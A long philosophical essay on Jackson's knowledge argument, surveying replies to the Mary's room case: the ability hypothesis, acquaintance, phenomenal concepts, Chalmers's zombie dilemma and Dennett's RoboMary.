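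Lewis also describes a machine that could be in Mary's position. One part stores what people tell it and reasons from that. Another part makes a template of each pattern it is shown and uses the template to recognise the pattern later. The machine might hold a full description of a pattern it has never been shown and still have no template for it, because nothing in its design turns descriptions into templates. When someone shows it the pattern, it gains an ability but no information. Lewis says only that we might be rather like that. The example shows that a wholly physical system can know everything about a pattern and still gain something from being shown it, but not that Mary gains nothing more than the machine does.

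### Missing from every lesson

Lewis calls what Jackson thinks Mary learns "phenomenal information". As Schwarz explains in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, Lewis uses "information" in a special sense, to mean whatever rules out possibilities. Learning that it is raining, for example, rules out every possibility in which it is dry. Phenomenal information would have to rule out possibilities that all the physical information leaves open, so red would have to look different in two physically identical possible worlds. Lewis accepted that a physicalist who granted this would have lost the argument.

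People believe in phenomenal information because lessons in physics would not tell Mary what red looks like. Lewis thinks that lessons in any other subject would fail too, even if there were non-physical things with their own laws and Mary studied those. If phenomenal information existed, it would be missing from every lesson, so the trouble can't be that physics covers only the physical. Churchland's objection about the dualist lecturer used the same fact, but Lewis also explains it by saying that Mary lacks an ability and that lessons are generally a poor way to impart abilities.

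A dualist can answer that phenomenal information is simply the kind that one can get only from experience, and Lewis has not shown that this is impossible. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, he argues that we should prefer the ability hypothesis because it explains everything that phenomenal information would explain and, unlike phenomenal information, is compatible with physicalism. Someone with no prior leaning towards physicalism will not be persuaded by that compatibility, and will have to judge the hypothesis by whether having these abilities is the same thing as knowing what red looks like.

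One common objection to Lewis is aimed at a claim he didn't make. The philosopher Brian Loar pointed out that Mary can now think, "If seeing red is like this, then it is not like that." An "if" clause has to state something true or false, which an ability can't be, so her new knowledge seems to be of something true or false. But Schwarz finds that Lewis never denied that Mary can think such new thoughts. He denied that they rule out any possible world she couldn't rule out before, and that having them is the same as knowing what red looks like.

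### Martha and cherry red

If knowing what it is like to see a colour is just having certain abilities, nobody could have the knowledge without the abilities, or the abilities without the knowledge. Conee offers a possible counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Martha is very good at visualising a shade that lies between two shades she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but someone tells her that it is midway between burgundy red and fire red, both of which she has seen. She could now picture cherry red whenever she liked. Conee says that until she does, she has the ability to imagine it but does not know what it is like to see it.

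This seems right. Someone who can multiply 17 by 23 in their head may not yet know the product, even though they could work it out in a few seconds. Likewise, Martha can have a way of finding out what cherry red looks like without yet knowing what it looks like.

The case is a stronger objection to Nemirow's version, which mentions only imagination, than to Lewis's. Lewis can reply that Martha has no memory of cherry red and may not yet be able to recognise it. But he can't rely much on memory, because he allowed that magic or very advanced neurosurgery could put someone who had never tasted Vegemite into the same state as someone who had, and that this person would know what it tastes like. As Cath (2024) notes in *Knowing what it is like and the three “Rs”*, such a person would have no experience of Vegemite to remember. Lewis must therefore rely mainly on recognition to distinguish Martha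 from someone who knows cherry red.

Raymont (1999), in *The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument*, argues against Lewis and Nemirow that people can sometimes recognise a type of visual experience the first time they have it, without working anything out. His evidence concerns Molyneux's question, which asks whether a person born blind who gained sight could tell a cube from a sphere by looking, having known them only by touch. *The Ability Hypothesis* (2016) defends Lewis and Nemirow against him on empirical grounds. Even if Raymont is right about cubes, it is hard to see how the result would carry over to red, because people can feel a cube's corners before they ever see them but cannot learn what a colour looks like by touch.

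A simpler repair is to require that Martha be able to call cherry red to mind without first constructing it from neighbouring shades. She gains that ability the first time she pictures the colour, which is also when she seems to gain the knowledge. The ability hypothesis can account for this case, but only if its supporters specify more exactly which abilities they mean.

### Knowing a colour only while looking at it

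Conee also imagined a Mary who cannot visualise anything. When she leaves her room and stares at a tomato, Conee says, she surely knows what it is like to see red, even though she can't imagine it. Nemirow replied that a Mary with no ability to imagine colour may also lack the knowledge. He argued that when we say people looking at a tomato know what red looks like, we assume that they can imagine it too. Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, finds this reply weak, since Conee agrees that the knowledge and the ability usually go together and denies only that they must.

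People with aphantasia, who form poor mental images or none, make the case less fanciful. Someone with aphantasia may be unable to picture their mother's face but recognise it immediately. Cath thinks such a person still knows what it is like to see their mother, because her face won't come as a surprise. If so, recognition can be enough without imagination. Cath suggests treating Lewis's three abilities as a cluster, no single one of which is necessary for knowing what an experience is like. Lewis could accept this amendment without giving up anything he needs against Jackson.

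Fine shades of colour are harder for Lewis's account to explain. If you look hard at one of many similar reds on a paint chart, you seem to know exactly how it looks. Once you are in the next room, though, you may be unable to picture that red as opposed to its neighbour on the chart, or to say which of the two it is if someone shows you one. We can see many more shades than we can remember. Michael Tye argued on these grounds in 2000 that a person could know what it is like to see a particular shade without having any of Lewis's abilities with respect to it.

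Tye considered replacing Lewis's abilities with the ability to single out your present experience in thought as "this", which you have only while looking. But he found a counterexample to that as well. If Mary is distracted when a red object first comes into view, she could think about her experience as "this" but doesn't, so she does not yet know what red is like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he settled on the view that you know what an experience is like if you are having it and know by introspection that it is like this, or if you have Lewis's abilities. The first alternative involves factual knowledge, so Tye had given up the claim that Mary learns nothing factual. He remained a physicalist by holding that the thought that the experience is like this is about a physical fact.

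The same encyclopedia reports Bence Nanay's suggestion that Mary acquires a different ability, that of telling one type of experience from another. You can tell your chosen red from its neighbour while both are in front of you. But if having this ability means only that you could tell them apart if shown both, Mary already had it in her black-and-white room, because her eyes were normal. If it means that you are telling them apart now, it is hard to distinguish from simply seeing them.

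A supporter of Lewis might deny that looking at the paint gives you knowledge of the exact shade. Perhaps we mistake the precision of the experience for precision in what we know. A milder reply could draw on Lee (2023), who argues in *Knowing what it's like* that such knowledge runs from exact to approximate, and that even Lewis, who never tasted Vegemite, had some idea of its taste. On this view, you take approximate knowledge of the red into the next room, and Lewis's abilities may account for that well. They don't account for the exact knowledge you seem to have had in front of the chart, and Mary's first look at a tomato seems to give her the same kind of knowledge.

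### Is knowing how also knowing that?

The objections so far accept that having an ability differs from knowing a fact. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected this in 2001. In their view, to know how to ride a bicycle is to know, of some way of riding, that it is a way for you to ride. You must also grasp this practically, as a rider does and someone who has only read manuals does not. They applied this analysis to Lewis's ability hypothesis. If Mary knows how to imagine red, she knows, of some way of imagining, that it is a way for her to imagine red. She would then gain factual knowledge in gaining the ability, as Jackson claimed and the ability hypothesis was meant to deny.

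Cath answers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, that neuroscience could have taught Mary in the room that a certain method is a way for someone to imagine red. She grasped this only in theory. After her release she knows the same truth under a practical guise, so she is in a new state of knowledge without having learned a new truth. Another answer, which Cath takes from Daniel Stoljar, is that Lewis could stop talking about know-how and say that knowing an experience consists in being able to remember, imagine and recognise it, whatever the right theory of know-how is.

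Either answer is an adequate reply to Stanley and Williamson. The first brings the ability hypothesis close to the view that Mary gets a new concept of a fact she already knew. The second leaves Lewis open to a different objection, that the abilities depend on the knowledge they are meant to replace.

Coleman (2009), in *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten*, makes this complaint by asking why nobody can learn to ride a bicycle from a book. A beginner has to learn how it feels to be balanced and to start toppling, then match those feelings to what the bicycle is doing. Someone learning to use chopsticks has to get used to how the right grip feels. Even a skilled ear-wiggler practises in front of a mirror until the right movement feels familiar. Coleman argues that each ability rests on knowing what some new sensation is like. If that knowledge is factual, acquiring the ability involves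 learning a fact. We would therefore have to settle whether Mary learns a fact before we could use these examples to show that she doesn't.

Coleman is right that the comparisons can't settle the matter by themselves, but he moves quickly from the sensation to knowledge of it. A feeling of toppling might train a rider's muscles without the rider first knowing what the feeling is like, just as Lewis's machine must be exposed to a pattern, but need not know about it, before it can make a template. Coleman replies that Mary is a conscious person, not a machine. That is true, but it leaves open whether experience in conscious people produces the ability directly or through knowledge. His examples do suggest that the rider must have had the feeling and paid attention to it, which is close to what Conee thinks the knowledge is.

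### Knowing a thing and not a truth

In 1994 Conee proposed that knowing a thing by acquaintance is a third kind of knowledge, distinct from knowing facts and knowing how to do things. It requires being aware of the thing in the most direct way possible, which for a quality such as the look of red is to experience it. So on his view, Mary comes to know the look of red just by seeing red and noticing the experience.

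A physicalist can then say that the look of red is a physical property of experiences, and that Mary knew every truth about it before she became acquainted with it. Similarly, a person might know every truth about Paris without having been there. On arriving, they would become acquainted with the city but might learn no new truth about it.

The acquaintance view easily handles the cases that trouble Lewis. The Mary who can't visualise anything is acquainted with red while she looks at the tomato, and you are acquainted with the exact shade of the paint while you look at the chart. Tye moved to the acquaintance view in 2009. On his version, Mary comes to know the colour red, which he identifies with what the experience of red is like for her. He holds that you know a particular shade simply by being conscious of it, even if you know no truths about it and no longer know it a few moments after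 you turn away.

It is less clear how acquaintance could last after the experience ends, yet most of us know what red looks like with our eyes shut. Conee allowed that Lewis's abilities might be part of knowing an experience after it has ended. Cath points out that the acquaintance theory could then be right about knowledge during the experience, and the ability theory about knowledge afterwards. Lewis had no strong reason to object, since he wrote in a later paper that Schwarz quotes that explanations in terms of abilities and of acquaintance "need not be taken as rival alternatives".

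Mary may learn a truth after all. She might well say, "I always wondered what it would be like to see red, and now I know." To wonder is to have a question, and the answer to a question is a truth. Stoljar points out that "what it is like" has two uses. Someone who hates what it is like to have a toothache hates a feeling, not a truth, and Conee can say that Mary knows the look of red in that sense. But her remark about wondering suggests that she also knows a truth that answers her question.

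Conee replies that Mary already had the answer. Before her release, she could point to someone looking at a tomato, think "that look", meaning the way the tomato looked to that person, and so know that red things have that look. This seems too easy. A child can point to a wrapped parcel and truly say, "My present is that," while still wondering what it is. When the paper comes off, the child sees the present and also gets an answer. If acquaintance with red gives Mary an answer in the same way, then she learns a truth, or at least grasps one in a new way, and the physicalist still has to explain how that truth could be physical.

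A physicalist could avoid this by saying that acquaintance is just having the experience. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, everyone agrees that Mary has a new experience when she leaves her room, so this would not explain why she seems to learn something. Conee also requires Mary to notice the experience, but noticing the look of red is very hard to separate from noticing that red looks like this.

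The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further objection from Brie Gertler. Mary can study a brain state by scanning it, so if the look of red is a physical property, we need to explain why having the experience should be the most direct way to know it. Gertler thinks a dualist can explain this and a physicalist can't. A physicalist might reply that a person's thoughts are connected to their own brain states in ways they aren't connected to anyone else's. That would explain why Mary needs to have the experience herself, but not why having it is more direct than using the scanner.

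### Fred's patients

Jackson's imagined surgeons give people Fred's visual system, but not knowledge of Fred's colours. Until the bandages come off, the patients are in the same position as Mary in her room, able to see a colour they have never seen. Coleman's distinction between a capacity and a skill is useful here. Having muscles that can move the ears is a capacity, while moving them well is a skill that a person must learn. The operation gives the patients a capacity, but they gain Lewis's abilities only after they have looked at tomatoes and seen the new colours.

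They would then be able to picture red1 and red2 with their eyes shut, remember first seeing them, and recognise them on a flower or a coat. If red2 were a new elementary hue, they might also be able to imagine blends they had never seen, such as red2 with a little blue in it, just as someone who has tasted Vegemite can imagine Vegemite ice cream. If red2 were only a shade between two familiar reds, a friend of Fred's with Martha's talent might be able to picture it without surgery. For that friend, surgery would add little beyond the ability to tell which tomatoes were red2.

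Sorting tomatoes is not one of the abilities that Lewis identifies with knowing what a colour is like. If the surgeons reversed the operation, the patients could no longer sort the tomatoes, but they would still know how red2 looks if they could still picture it. A machine with the right sensor could sort tomatoes without meeting any of Lewis's conditions. So even if the monkeys Dalton and Sam had learned to separate every red from every green, their choices alone would not have shown that they could remember or imagine either colour.

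Lewis and Conee might disagree about some real patients, the adults with achromatopsia who said after treatment that red glowed. On Conee's view, these patients know what the glow is like whenever they notice it, whereas Lewis thinks that knowing what it is like depends on what they can do afterwards. Researchers could test what they can do by asking them to call the glow to mind in a dark room, or by showing them several unfamiliar effects on another day and seeing whether they recognise the right one.

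### A tetrachromat who never noticed

cDa29 had no idea that her colour vision was unusual. What she didn't know was something about other people. She had been looking at her own colours all her life, and presumably she could remember and recognise them, so both theories imply that she knew how they looked. She was like Fred before he found out that his friends could not follow him.

A different woman might have a working fourth cone, and a brain that uses it, but never have noticed the difference it makes. She has seen the nearly pure yellow of a sodium street lamp and the mixed yellow of a television screen thousands of times, and has always thought of both as yellow. If she has noticed how each looks, on Conee's view she is acquainted with both colours and has only failed to compare them. If she has never paid attention to either, she is like Tye's distracted Mary and has yet to learn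 what they look like.

Lewis's answer depends on how finely she can imagine and recognise yellows. If she pictures the lamp and the screen in exactly the same way, she lacks the abilities that go with each particular yellow and has only what Lee calls approximate knowledge, although she would tell the two apart at once if she saw them together. She could improve on that knowledge without surgery by looking at the two lights side by side, whereas a trichromat would still see only one yellow.

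## Does first sight of a colour bring a new concept of a known fact?

When Mary leaves her room, she might say, "So this is how tomatoes look to other people." Her statement can be true or false, unlike an ability or an acquaintance. Most physicalists reply that she already knew, in scientific terms, the fact that makes it true, and that only her concept of that fact is new.

### Water and H₂O

A cook can know that a pan is full of water without knowing that it is full of H₂O. A chemistry lesson would teach the cook this, but there is only one fact about what fills the pan, and the cook already knew it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John knows that John is in Amsterdam, but he has forgotten that he is John and thinks that he himself is in Venice. When his memory returns, he learns that he is in Amsterdam, but many philosophers would say that he learns no new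 fact about where anyone is. If Mary is like the cook or John, her knowledge was incomplete even though she knew every fact, and Jackson's argument fails at the step from new knowledge to new facts.

Physicalists also often draw on the philosopher Saul Kripke's argument that water could not have been anything other than H₂O, although nobody could have discovered this by thought alone. Similarly, the look of red might necessarily be a property of the brain, even if Mary could not have worked out from her books which look that property was.

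Jackson objected in 1995 that the cook is ignorant only because the cook doesn't have the whole story. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, knowing that H₂O covers most of the planet isn't enough to deduce that water does. You can deduce it if you also know that H₂O fills the lakes, looks clear, has little or no taste and is what people call "water". Mary has the whole physical story, so if physicalism were true, she should be able to deduce how red looks.

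Having two ways of knowing one thing also raises a problem for the physicalist. People could know Venus as the morning star without realising that it was the evening star because the planet has two properties, its visibility in the morning and its visibility in the evening. If Mary has two ways of thinking about the experience of red, perhaps the experience also has two properties, and her science covered only one of them. The physicalist would then be explaining her new knowledge by relying on a non-physical property, which physicalism rejects.

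Polcyn (2007), in *Brian Loar on Physicalism and Phenomenal Concepts*, observes that arguments against physicalism usually start from a gap between concepts and infer a gap in the world. Physicalists who favour this reply try to explain the gap between concepts without accepting a gap in the world. They appeal to phenomenal concepts, which are concepts of experiences. On the usual account, people can have these concepts only if they have had the experiences. To answer both objections, physicalists need concepts that nobody could derive from a physical description and that do not pick out an experience through some further property.

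### Concepts that come from looking

Someone walking in a desert may notice an unfamiliar cactus and later think, "There's another of those." The philosopher David Chalmers (2006) uses a case like this in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* to explain Brian Loar's 1990 proposal. The walker has a recognitional concept, which requires no theory of cacti. A botanist may have a theoretical concept of the same species, and neither could discover by thought alone that they were thinking of the same species.

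The walker recognises the cactus by how it looks, which is a further property. Loar held that we recognise the experience of red by the experience itself, without relying on a further property. The property that triggers Mary's new concept could then be the same brain property that her textbooks describe.

David Papineau suggested in a 2002 book that such a concept might work like quotation. We can mention a word by putting it between quotation marks, and we can think about an experience by having or imagining it and thinking "the experience: ___", with the experience filling the blank. He later gave up the comparison in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, but kept the idea that the thought contains a version of the experience it is about.

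On the later account, seeing a strange bird in the garden leaves a sensory template in the mind, which can be reactivated by seeing the bird again or imagining it. The kind of information you store with the template determines what you use it to think about. If you expect to see the same missing claw next time, you are thinking about one particular bird. If you expect any bird like it to eat seeds, you are thinking about a species. If you expect what you are encountering to stop when you close your eyes and go fuzzy when you are tired, you are thinking about the experience of seeing the bird.

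Mary has no template for red until something red has activated her visual system. In her room she can think about other people's experience of red in scientific terms, but she can't think "seeing red is *that* experience", because she has nothing to put in the place of "that". Papineau considers this harmless to physicalism because the thought she gains on seeing red is about the same brain process as her old ones. He adds that she lacks the thought beforehand only because humans happen not to be born with a template for red. If they were, Mary could imagine red in her black-and-white room and know what seeing it was like.

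His account seems to rule out an ordinary thought. Some time after her release, Mary might think, "I am not having that experience now, or imagining it." If every thought about the experience contained a version of it, this one could never be true. Papineau replies that she can copy what she has stored with the template into a separate mental file, which lets her think about the experience without picturing red. She could not have made the file if she had never seen red.

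Both theories predict that, however much physical information people have, they can still think that all of it might be true and *this* feeling absent, as *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy* describes. Papineau says that he too has the intuition that experiences are something more than brain states, and he offers an explanation. You feel or imagine some pain when you think about pain through a phenomenal concept, but not when you think about the firing of neurons, so talk of neurons seems to leave the pain out. But a thought about measles is still about measles even though it doesn't give you the disease. The explanation suggests that we would have the same intuition even if pain were the firing of neurons, which makes the intuition poor evidence against physicalism, but it does not prove that pain is the firing of neurons.

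Other physicalists see no need for a special kind of concept. If someone knows that the morning star is a planet and later finds out that the evening star is one, we say they have learned something, even though both are Venus. Perhaps we say that Mary learns something for the same reason. The puzzle would then be about how reports of knowledge work, not about consciousness. But this leaves Jackson's 1995 objection unanswered. Anyone with a full account of Venus's orbit could deduce that the morning star is the evening star, whereas Mary does not seem able to deduce how red looks from a full account of vision.

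John Perry suggested in 2001 that Mary's new concept works like "here" or "now". When she thinks that seeing red is like *this*, she refers by introspection to a brain state she already knew about, much as John finds his own place on a map he already had. Chalmers objects that only John could know every objective fact and still not know that he is John in Amsterdam, because that isn't true of anyone else. But anyone could know every physical fact and still not know how a tomato looks to Mary. Fred's friends, for example, know who he is, where he is and which tomato he is looking at, but they still don't know how red2 looks.

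### Marianna's mistake

Nida-Rümelin's Marianna sees colours before she learns which is which, so she gets phenomenal concepts before she can use them to learn about other people. In the original story (*What Mary Couldn't Know*, Nida-Rümelin 1995), psychologists ask her which of four slides, one of them blue, shows the colour that other people see in the sky. The red slide impresses her most, and she remembers being told how beautiful a summer sky is, so she points to the red slide and says, "I believe it's this one."

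Marianna learned long ago that the sky looks blue to other people, and she still believes it. She now also believes that it looks to them the way the red slide looks to her. The two beliefs can't both be true, but she has no way to notice the conflict, because she holds the first through the word "blue" and the second through a new phenomenal concept.

Her mistake shows that the ability and acquaintance theories leave something out. She has seen blue and noticed how it looks, and she could presumably remember, imagine and recognise it, so on either theory she knows what seeing blue is like. Yet she is wrong about how the sky looks to other people. Seeing the slides gave her the concepts she needed to ask how it looks to them, but not the answer. The new-concept reply can account both for her gaining those concepts and for her later learning the answer.

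With Mary's education and a brain scanner, Marianna might be able to correct her mistake without seeing the sky. She could check which slide puts her brain into the state that the sky produces in other people, and choose the blue one. There is no such obvious way to acquire the concepts themselves without seeing colours. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker used this difference against Perry in 2008, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Discovering that the sky looks like *this* resembles John's discovery about Amsterdam, but the puzzling part of Mary's progress comes earlier, when she first has a colour to wonder about.

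### A patient with Fred's receptor

Suppose surgeons add Fred's extra receptor to a patient's eyes and leave her brain as it was. After her brain has learned to use the new signals, she walks through a gallery of abstract paintings and sees a colour she has never seen before. Like Marianna after her first step, she can now remember the colour, look for it elsewhere and wonder whether it is what Fred calls red2.

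She could then visit Fred and look at his tomatoes. She also sees two groups, and once he tells her which is which, she can use his words as he does. But it isn't clear that she has taken Marianna's second step, because she shares Fred's receptor but not the rest of his visual system. She might sort every tomato as Fred does even though red2 looks to her like a slightly orange red and to him like a colour she has never seen. If so, what she learned in the gallery was only about her own experience.

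For a physicalist, whether red2 looks the same to both of them depends on their brains, which will be alike in some respects and different in others. To settle the question by comparing the two brains, we would need to know which respects matter, and we can't learn that from a theory of phenomenal concepts. Papineau is inclined to think that experiences depend on what brain states do, not what they are made of, though he says that his defence of physicalism doesn't require this. Scientists who study red can compare many people who seem to see it alike, but for red2 they would have only Fred and his patients, and whether these people see it alike is the question they would be trying to answer.

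### Chalmers's dilemma

Physicalists usually want phenomenal concepts to explain why Mary's physical knowledge leaves her ignorant. They also want it to be possible in principle to explain in physical terms why humans have such concepts. Chalmers argues that no concept can meet both requirements.

He asks us to consider zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to us but without experiences. He assumes that zombies are conceivable, meaning at least that nobody could rule them out by reasoning alone, but not that they could exist. The physicalists he is addressing typically agree that zombies are conceivable. Let P be the complete physical truth about the world. Let C be the claim that people have phenomenal concepts, with whatever special features a given theory says they have. Let E be our epistemic situation, meaning which of our beliefs about experience are true and which count as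 knowledge. The argument runs as follows.

1. P without E is conceivable.
2. If so, then either P without C is conceivable or C without E is.
3. If P without C is conceivable, then P cannot explain C.
4. If C without E is conceivable, then C cannot explain E.
5. So either P cannot explain C, or C cannot explain E.

Chalmers supports the first premise with Zombie Mary, who has no conscious experience and, like Mary, leaves a black-and-white room. She becomes able to group red things by sight, and she can think, "I am in this state now." But there is nothing it is like for her to see red, so she doesn't gain the knowledge that Mary gains.

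If Zombie Mary doesn't gain Mary's new concept, then having the right physical make-up does not guarantee having the concept, as far as anyone can tell by reasoning, and the concept is as hard to explain physically as experience was. If she does gain it, the concept is not enough to give her Mary's knowledge, so it can't explain that knowledge in Mary.

Chalmers thinks that Loar's concepts are too rich for physics to explain and that Papineau's, as the 2002 book describes them, are too thin to explain what Mary learns. Loar relies on the idea that an experience presents itself to us directly, but he doesn't explain how a brain state could do that. An engineer could build something like Papineau's concepts by making a system that embeds one of its own states in a thought about that state. But if the engineer replaced this state with a different one that did the same job, the system's knowledge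 would not change, so it seems never to have known what the original state was like.

### Can a physicalist escape it?

Papineau accepts either answer about Zombie Mary, because he thinks we can conceive of phenomenal concepts in two ways. If we think of them by way of the experiences they contain, we can imagine physical duplicates who lack them. He explains this in the same way as he explained why we can imagine duplicates without experiences. A physical description of the concept doesn't make us feel what the concept contains. Chalmers objects that such explanations never end or are circular, since we could next ask about the concepts we use to think about phenomenal concepts. Papineau replies that he is happy to continue for as long as Chalmers is.

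If we think of the concepts in terms of what they do, Zombie Mary has them too. On Papineau's view, she is then in the same position as Mary. She has to leave her room to get the concept, she uses it to learn that seeing red is *that* state, and she may well come to feel that science has left something out. Papineau holds that any physical duplicate of Mary would have experiences, so he thinks we misdescribe Zombie Mary when we imagine her without them.

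Chalmers answers that Papineau's zombies differ from the ones in the original argument. Papineau's zombies lack experience but have something else in its place, and they know as much about that as we know about experience. Such beings may be conceivable, but people who imagine a zombie usually imagine a being with a far poorer inner life than ours, and Chalmers's argument requires only that this kind of zombie is conceivable too.

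Murillo-Lara argues that zombies can't share our epistemic situation because they lack a kind of mental state we have, and not for the reason Chalmers gives. If sharing it takes all our psychological attributes, a zombie's failure to share it doesn't count against a theory of phenomenal concepts. Similarly, a deaf person with a good memory doesn't refute a theory of how people remember voices. This seems fair, but Chalmers could reply that the theory of memory then depends on hearing, and that a theory of phenomenal concepts likewise depends on experience, which physicalists were trying to explain.

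A physicalist can still insist that experience just is a brain process and that this identity needs no further explanation. But as Chalmers points out, someone entitled to say this never needed to appeal to phenomenal concepts. He concludes that phenomenal concepts give physicalism no support, though he doesn't claim to have refuted it here.

That conclusion is probably right, but Jackson's argument still faces a problem. Chalmers himself mentions that a physicalist could use phenomenal concepts to explain only Mary's new knowledge, and answer the zombie argument some other way. Mary would then have to be able to learn all about the structure of these concepts while still in her room, which she could do if they work through templates, as Papineau proposes. She could read that human brains form a template for red only after exposure to something red, and work out that on her release she would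 have a thought she cannot yet have.

Mary would be waiting to find out how red looks, but philosophers disagree about whether her new concept will tell her anything about the nature of that experience. Philip Goff argued in 2017 that if it does, physicalism is false, since physicalism implies that she already knew the experience's complete nature. Papineau thinks it does not, because people can think about their pain through a phenomenal concept while knowing nothing about what pain physically is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites two works from 2023 that support Jackson's claim that Mary learns a new fact. In *The Matter of Consciousness*, Torin Alter suggests that becoming acquainted with a quality puts her in a position to learn the new truth that an experience has this quality. Moran agrees that the fact is new to her but counts it as physical.

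When we look hard at something red, we do seem to learn what the experience is in itself. This impression supports Goff less than it may appear to, because if Papineau is right, our concept of the experience contains the experience. The concept would then seem to leave nothing out, whether or not the experience had a physical nature that we couldn't see.

### Could Mary have had the concept all along?

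People can think about things they hardly understand. Someone with no idea what a quark is can wonder whether quarks are heavy, because they use the word to mean whatever physicists mean by it. In 2009 Derek Ball and Michael Tye argued that Mary can think about the experience of red in the same way. She learned the phrase "what it is like to see red" from people who had seen red, and by deferring to them she could use their concept. If so, she doesn't get a new concept when she leaves her room, and the physicalist reply no longer explains what she learns. Tye had recommended this reply to physicalists in *A Theory of Phenomenal Concepts* (2003), but now gave it up. Ball thought that the knowledge argument would fail too, because it also depends on there being phenomenal concepts.

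Alter answered in 2013 that having a concept by deference is different from mastering it. Mary has the concept of red in her room, but she masters it only when she sees red, and this is the progress that matters to the knowledge argument. A physicalist can use the same answer to say that she comes to master a concept of something she already knew about. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument*, Chalmers makes a related distinction between a concept of red that depends on the speaker's community and other concepts of red.

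But if mastering the concept of red just means knowing what red looks like, Alter's answer only restates that Mary didn't know this before and does now. A physicalist needs an account of mastery that doesn't presuppose this knowledge, and Papineau's templates could supply one.

Papineau also has an example that counts against Ball and Tye, although he uses it for another purpose. Someone shows Mary a piece of coloured paper without telling her what colour it is. Later, back among greys, she thinks, "I am not having that experience now." She can't be using a concept borrowed from her teachers, because she doesn't know which of their colour words applies. So she has gained a new way of thinking about a colour, whether or not we call it a new concept. Marianna needed the same thing to make her mistake about the sky.

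Fred's friends can borrow the word "red2" from him. They can wonder whether a certain flower is red2, or bet on which tomatoes he will put in that group. But Fred had nobody to borrow it from, and a chain of borrowing has to end with someone who understands the word in some other way. The chain for "quark" ends with physicists, who understand the word because they know the theory. The scientists who examined Fred know far more theory about his vision than he does, but they have to defer to him about how red2 looks, because he has seen it.

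## Could complete physical knowledge reveal what a new colour looks like?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that if Mary really knew every physical fact about colour vision, she would already know what red looks like and would learn nothing from seeing her first tomato. Few physicalists make a claim this strong.

### The blue banana

Dennett, in *Qualia Disqualified*, a chapter of a 1991 book, gives Jackson's story a new ending. Mary's captors decide to let her see colours, and as a trick they start with a bright blue banana. She immediately tells them that bananas are yellow and this one is blue. She could tell because she knew all the physical causes and effects of colour vision, and had already written down what a yellow or a blue object would do to her nervous system, including which thoughts it would lead her to have.

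Dennett uses his ending to show that Jackson's doesn't prove Mary learns something. He doesn't claim it proves that she learns nothing. He argues that nobody can really imagine knowing every physical fact, so people imagine someone who knows a great deal, and red would surprise that person. He compares this to imagining that Mary is very rich in order to work out what would follow if she owned everything.

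Dennett's banana example does not show that Mary knew what blue looks like before she saw it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, she could detect the trick with a brain scanner, just as Marianna could have corrected her mistake about the sky. She might still be finding out what blue looks like at the moment she identifies it. Dennett later insisted that he had meant something stronger, that she had worked out in advance exactly what seeing blue would be like. In *Sweet Dreams* (2005), he jokes that she deduced the look of red in a proof of 4,765 steps and then needed only another 300 for green. When an imaginary opponent protests that nobody can deduce how a colour looks without having seen one, Dennett calls this a "folk theorem" and asks for evidence.

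Dennett has a better argument in the 1991 chapter. Suppose yellow has a striking effect on the brain that no other colour has. Most people would accept that Mary could look for this effect in herself and, if it was missing, tell that a new colour was not yellow. Dennett thinks that because she knows all the effects of every colour, she could build on this to reach complete knowledge in advance. He compares her to a forger. The spies Julius and Ethel Rosenberg tore a cardboard box in two so that strangers could identify each other by fitting the halves together. The torn edge was too complicated to reproduce by ordinary means, but someone with enough information about it could have cut a matching piece.

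This works if a colour's effects on us are all there is to how it looks. Otherwise, Mary could have every way of identifying blue and still not know how it looks. Howard Robinson objected in 1993 that knowing what you would say and do differs from knowing what an experience is like. Dennett replied that nobody had yet explained or defended such a difference. He is right that his critics often just assert that there is one. George Graham and Terry Horgan, for example, wrote that "surely" Mary would be surprised and delighted, and Dennett says an alarm bell should ring whenever a philosopher uses that word. His reply shows that Jackson's premise is open to dispute, but not that it is false.

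### RoboMary

Dennett imagined a robot version of Mary to show how she might work out what red looks like. RoboMary is a Mark 19, a type of robot that normally sees in colour, but she has black-and-white cameras. The rest of her hardware can handle colour. While she waits for new cameras, she studies how other Mark 19s encode a million shades as numbers. She writes a program that looks up the usual colour of whatever is in front of her and inserts the right numbers into the picture, so that a banana registers as yellow. Then she compares her numbers with those inside other Mark 19s and corrects any errors. When the colour cameras arrive, she notices no difference and has to check that she is using them.

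An obvious objection is that RoboMary has given herself colour experiences early. Dennett thinks this is a legitimate use of her imagination, but he also tells a version that forbids it. Locked RoboMary has software that strips every colour value out of her visual system, so she can neither see nor imagine red. She uses spare memory to build a model of herself without the lock. She looks at a tomato, which appears grey, and records the thousands of reactions that follow, which Dennett calls state A. She then works out how her model would react to the same tomato in colour, which he calls state B, and adjusts herself until she is in state B too. State B is the condition that seeing red would have put her in, with the same dispositions to think and react, but it is not itself an experience of red. Dennett says that she now knows what it is like to see a red tomato, and that nothing will surprise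 her when the lock comes off.

Alter, in *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience*, agrees that RoboMary ends up with this knowledge but denies that she deduced it. He accepts that people could know what red looks like without having seen it. For example, lightning might, by an enormous coincidence, rearrange Mary's brain into the state that seeing a rose would have left it in. But Jackson's argument requires only that Mary can't deduce what red looks like from physical facts, so the lightning case doesn't refute it.

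Alter illustrates the difference with two ways of learning that the angles of a trapezoid add up to 360 degrees. One person proves it from Euclid's axioms. Another uses a futuristic device that puts the user's brain into the state of someone who knows the answer, but works only if the user thinks about the axioms for a few seconds. Both people use the axioms, but only the first deduces anything. Alter thinks RoboMary is like the second person. *From the Knowledge Argument to Mental Substance* (2016) also objects that Dennett confuses getting into the right state with working out what the experience would be like.

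Alter and Sven Walter put this objection to Dennett before he published. He answered that he didn't see why it mattered, because it relied on "an improbable and extravagant distinction" between deduction and other ways of using knowledge to enlighten oneself. Alter replies that the premise Dennett attacks is a claim about deduction, so he can't set deduction aside.

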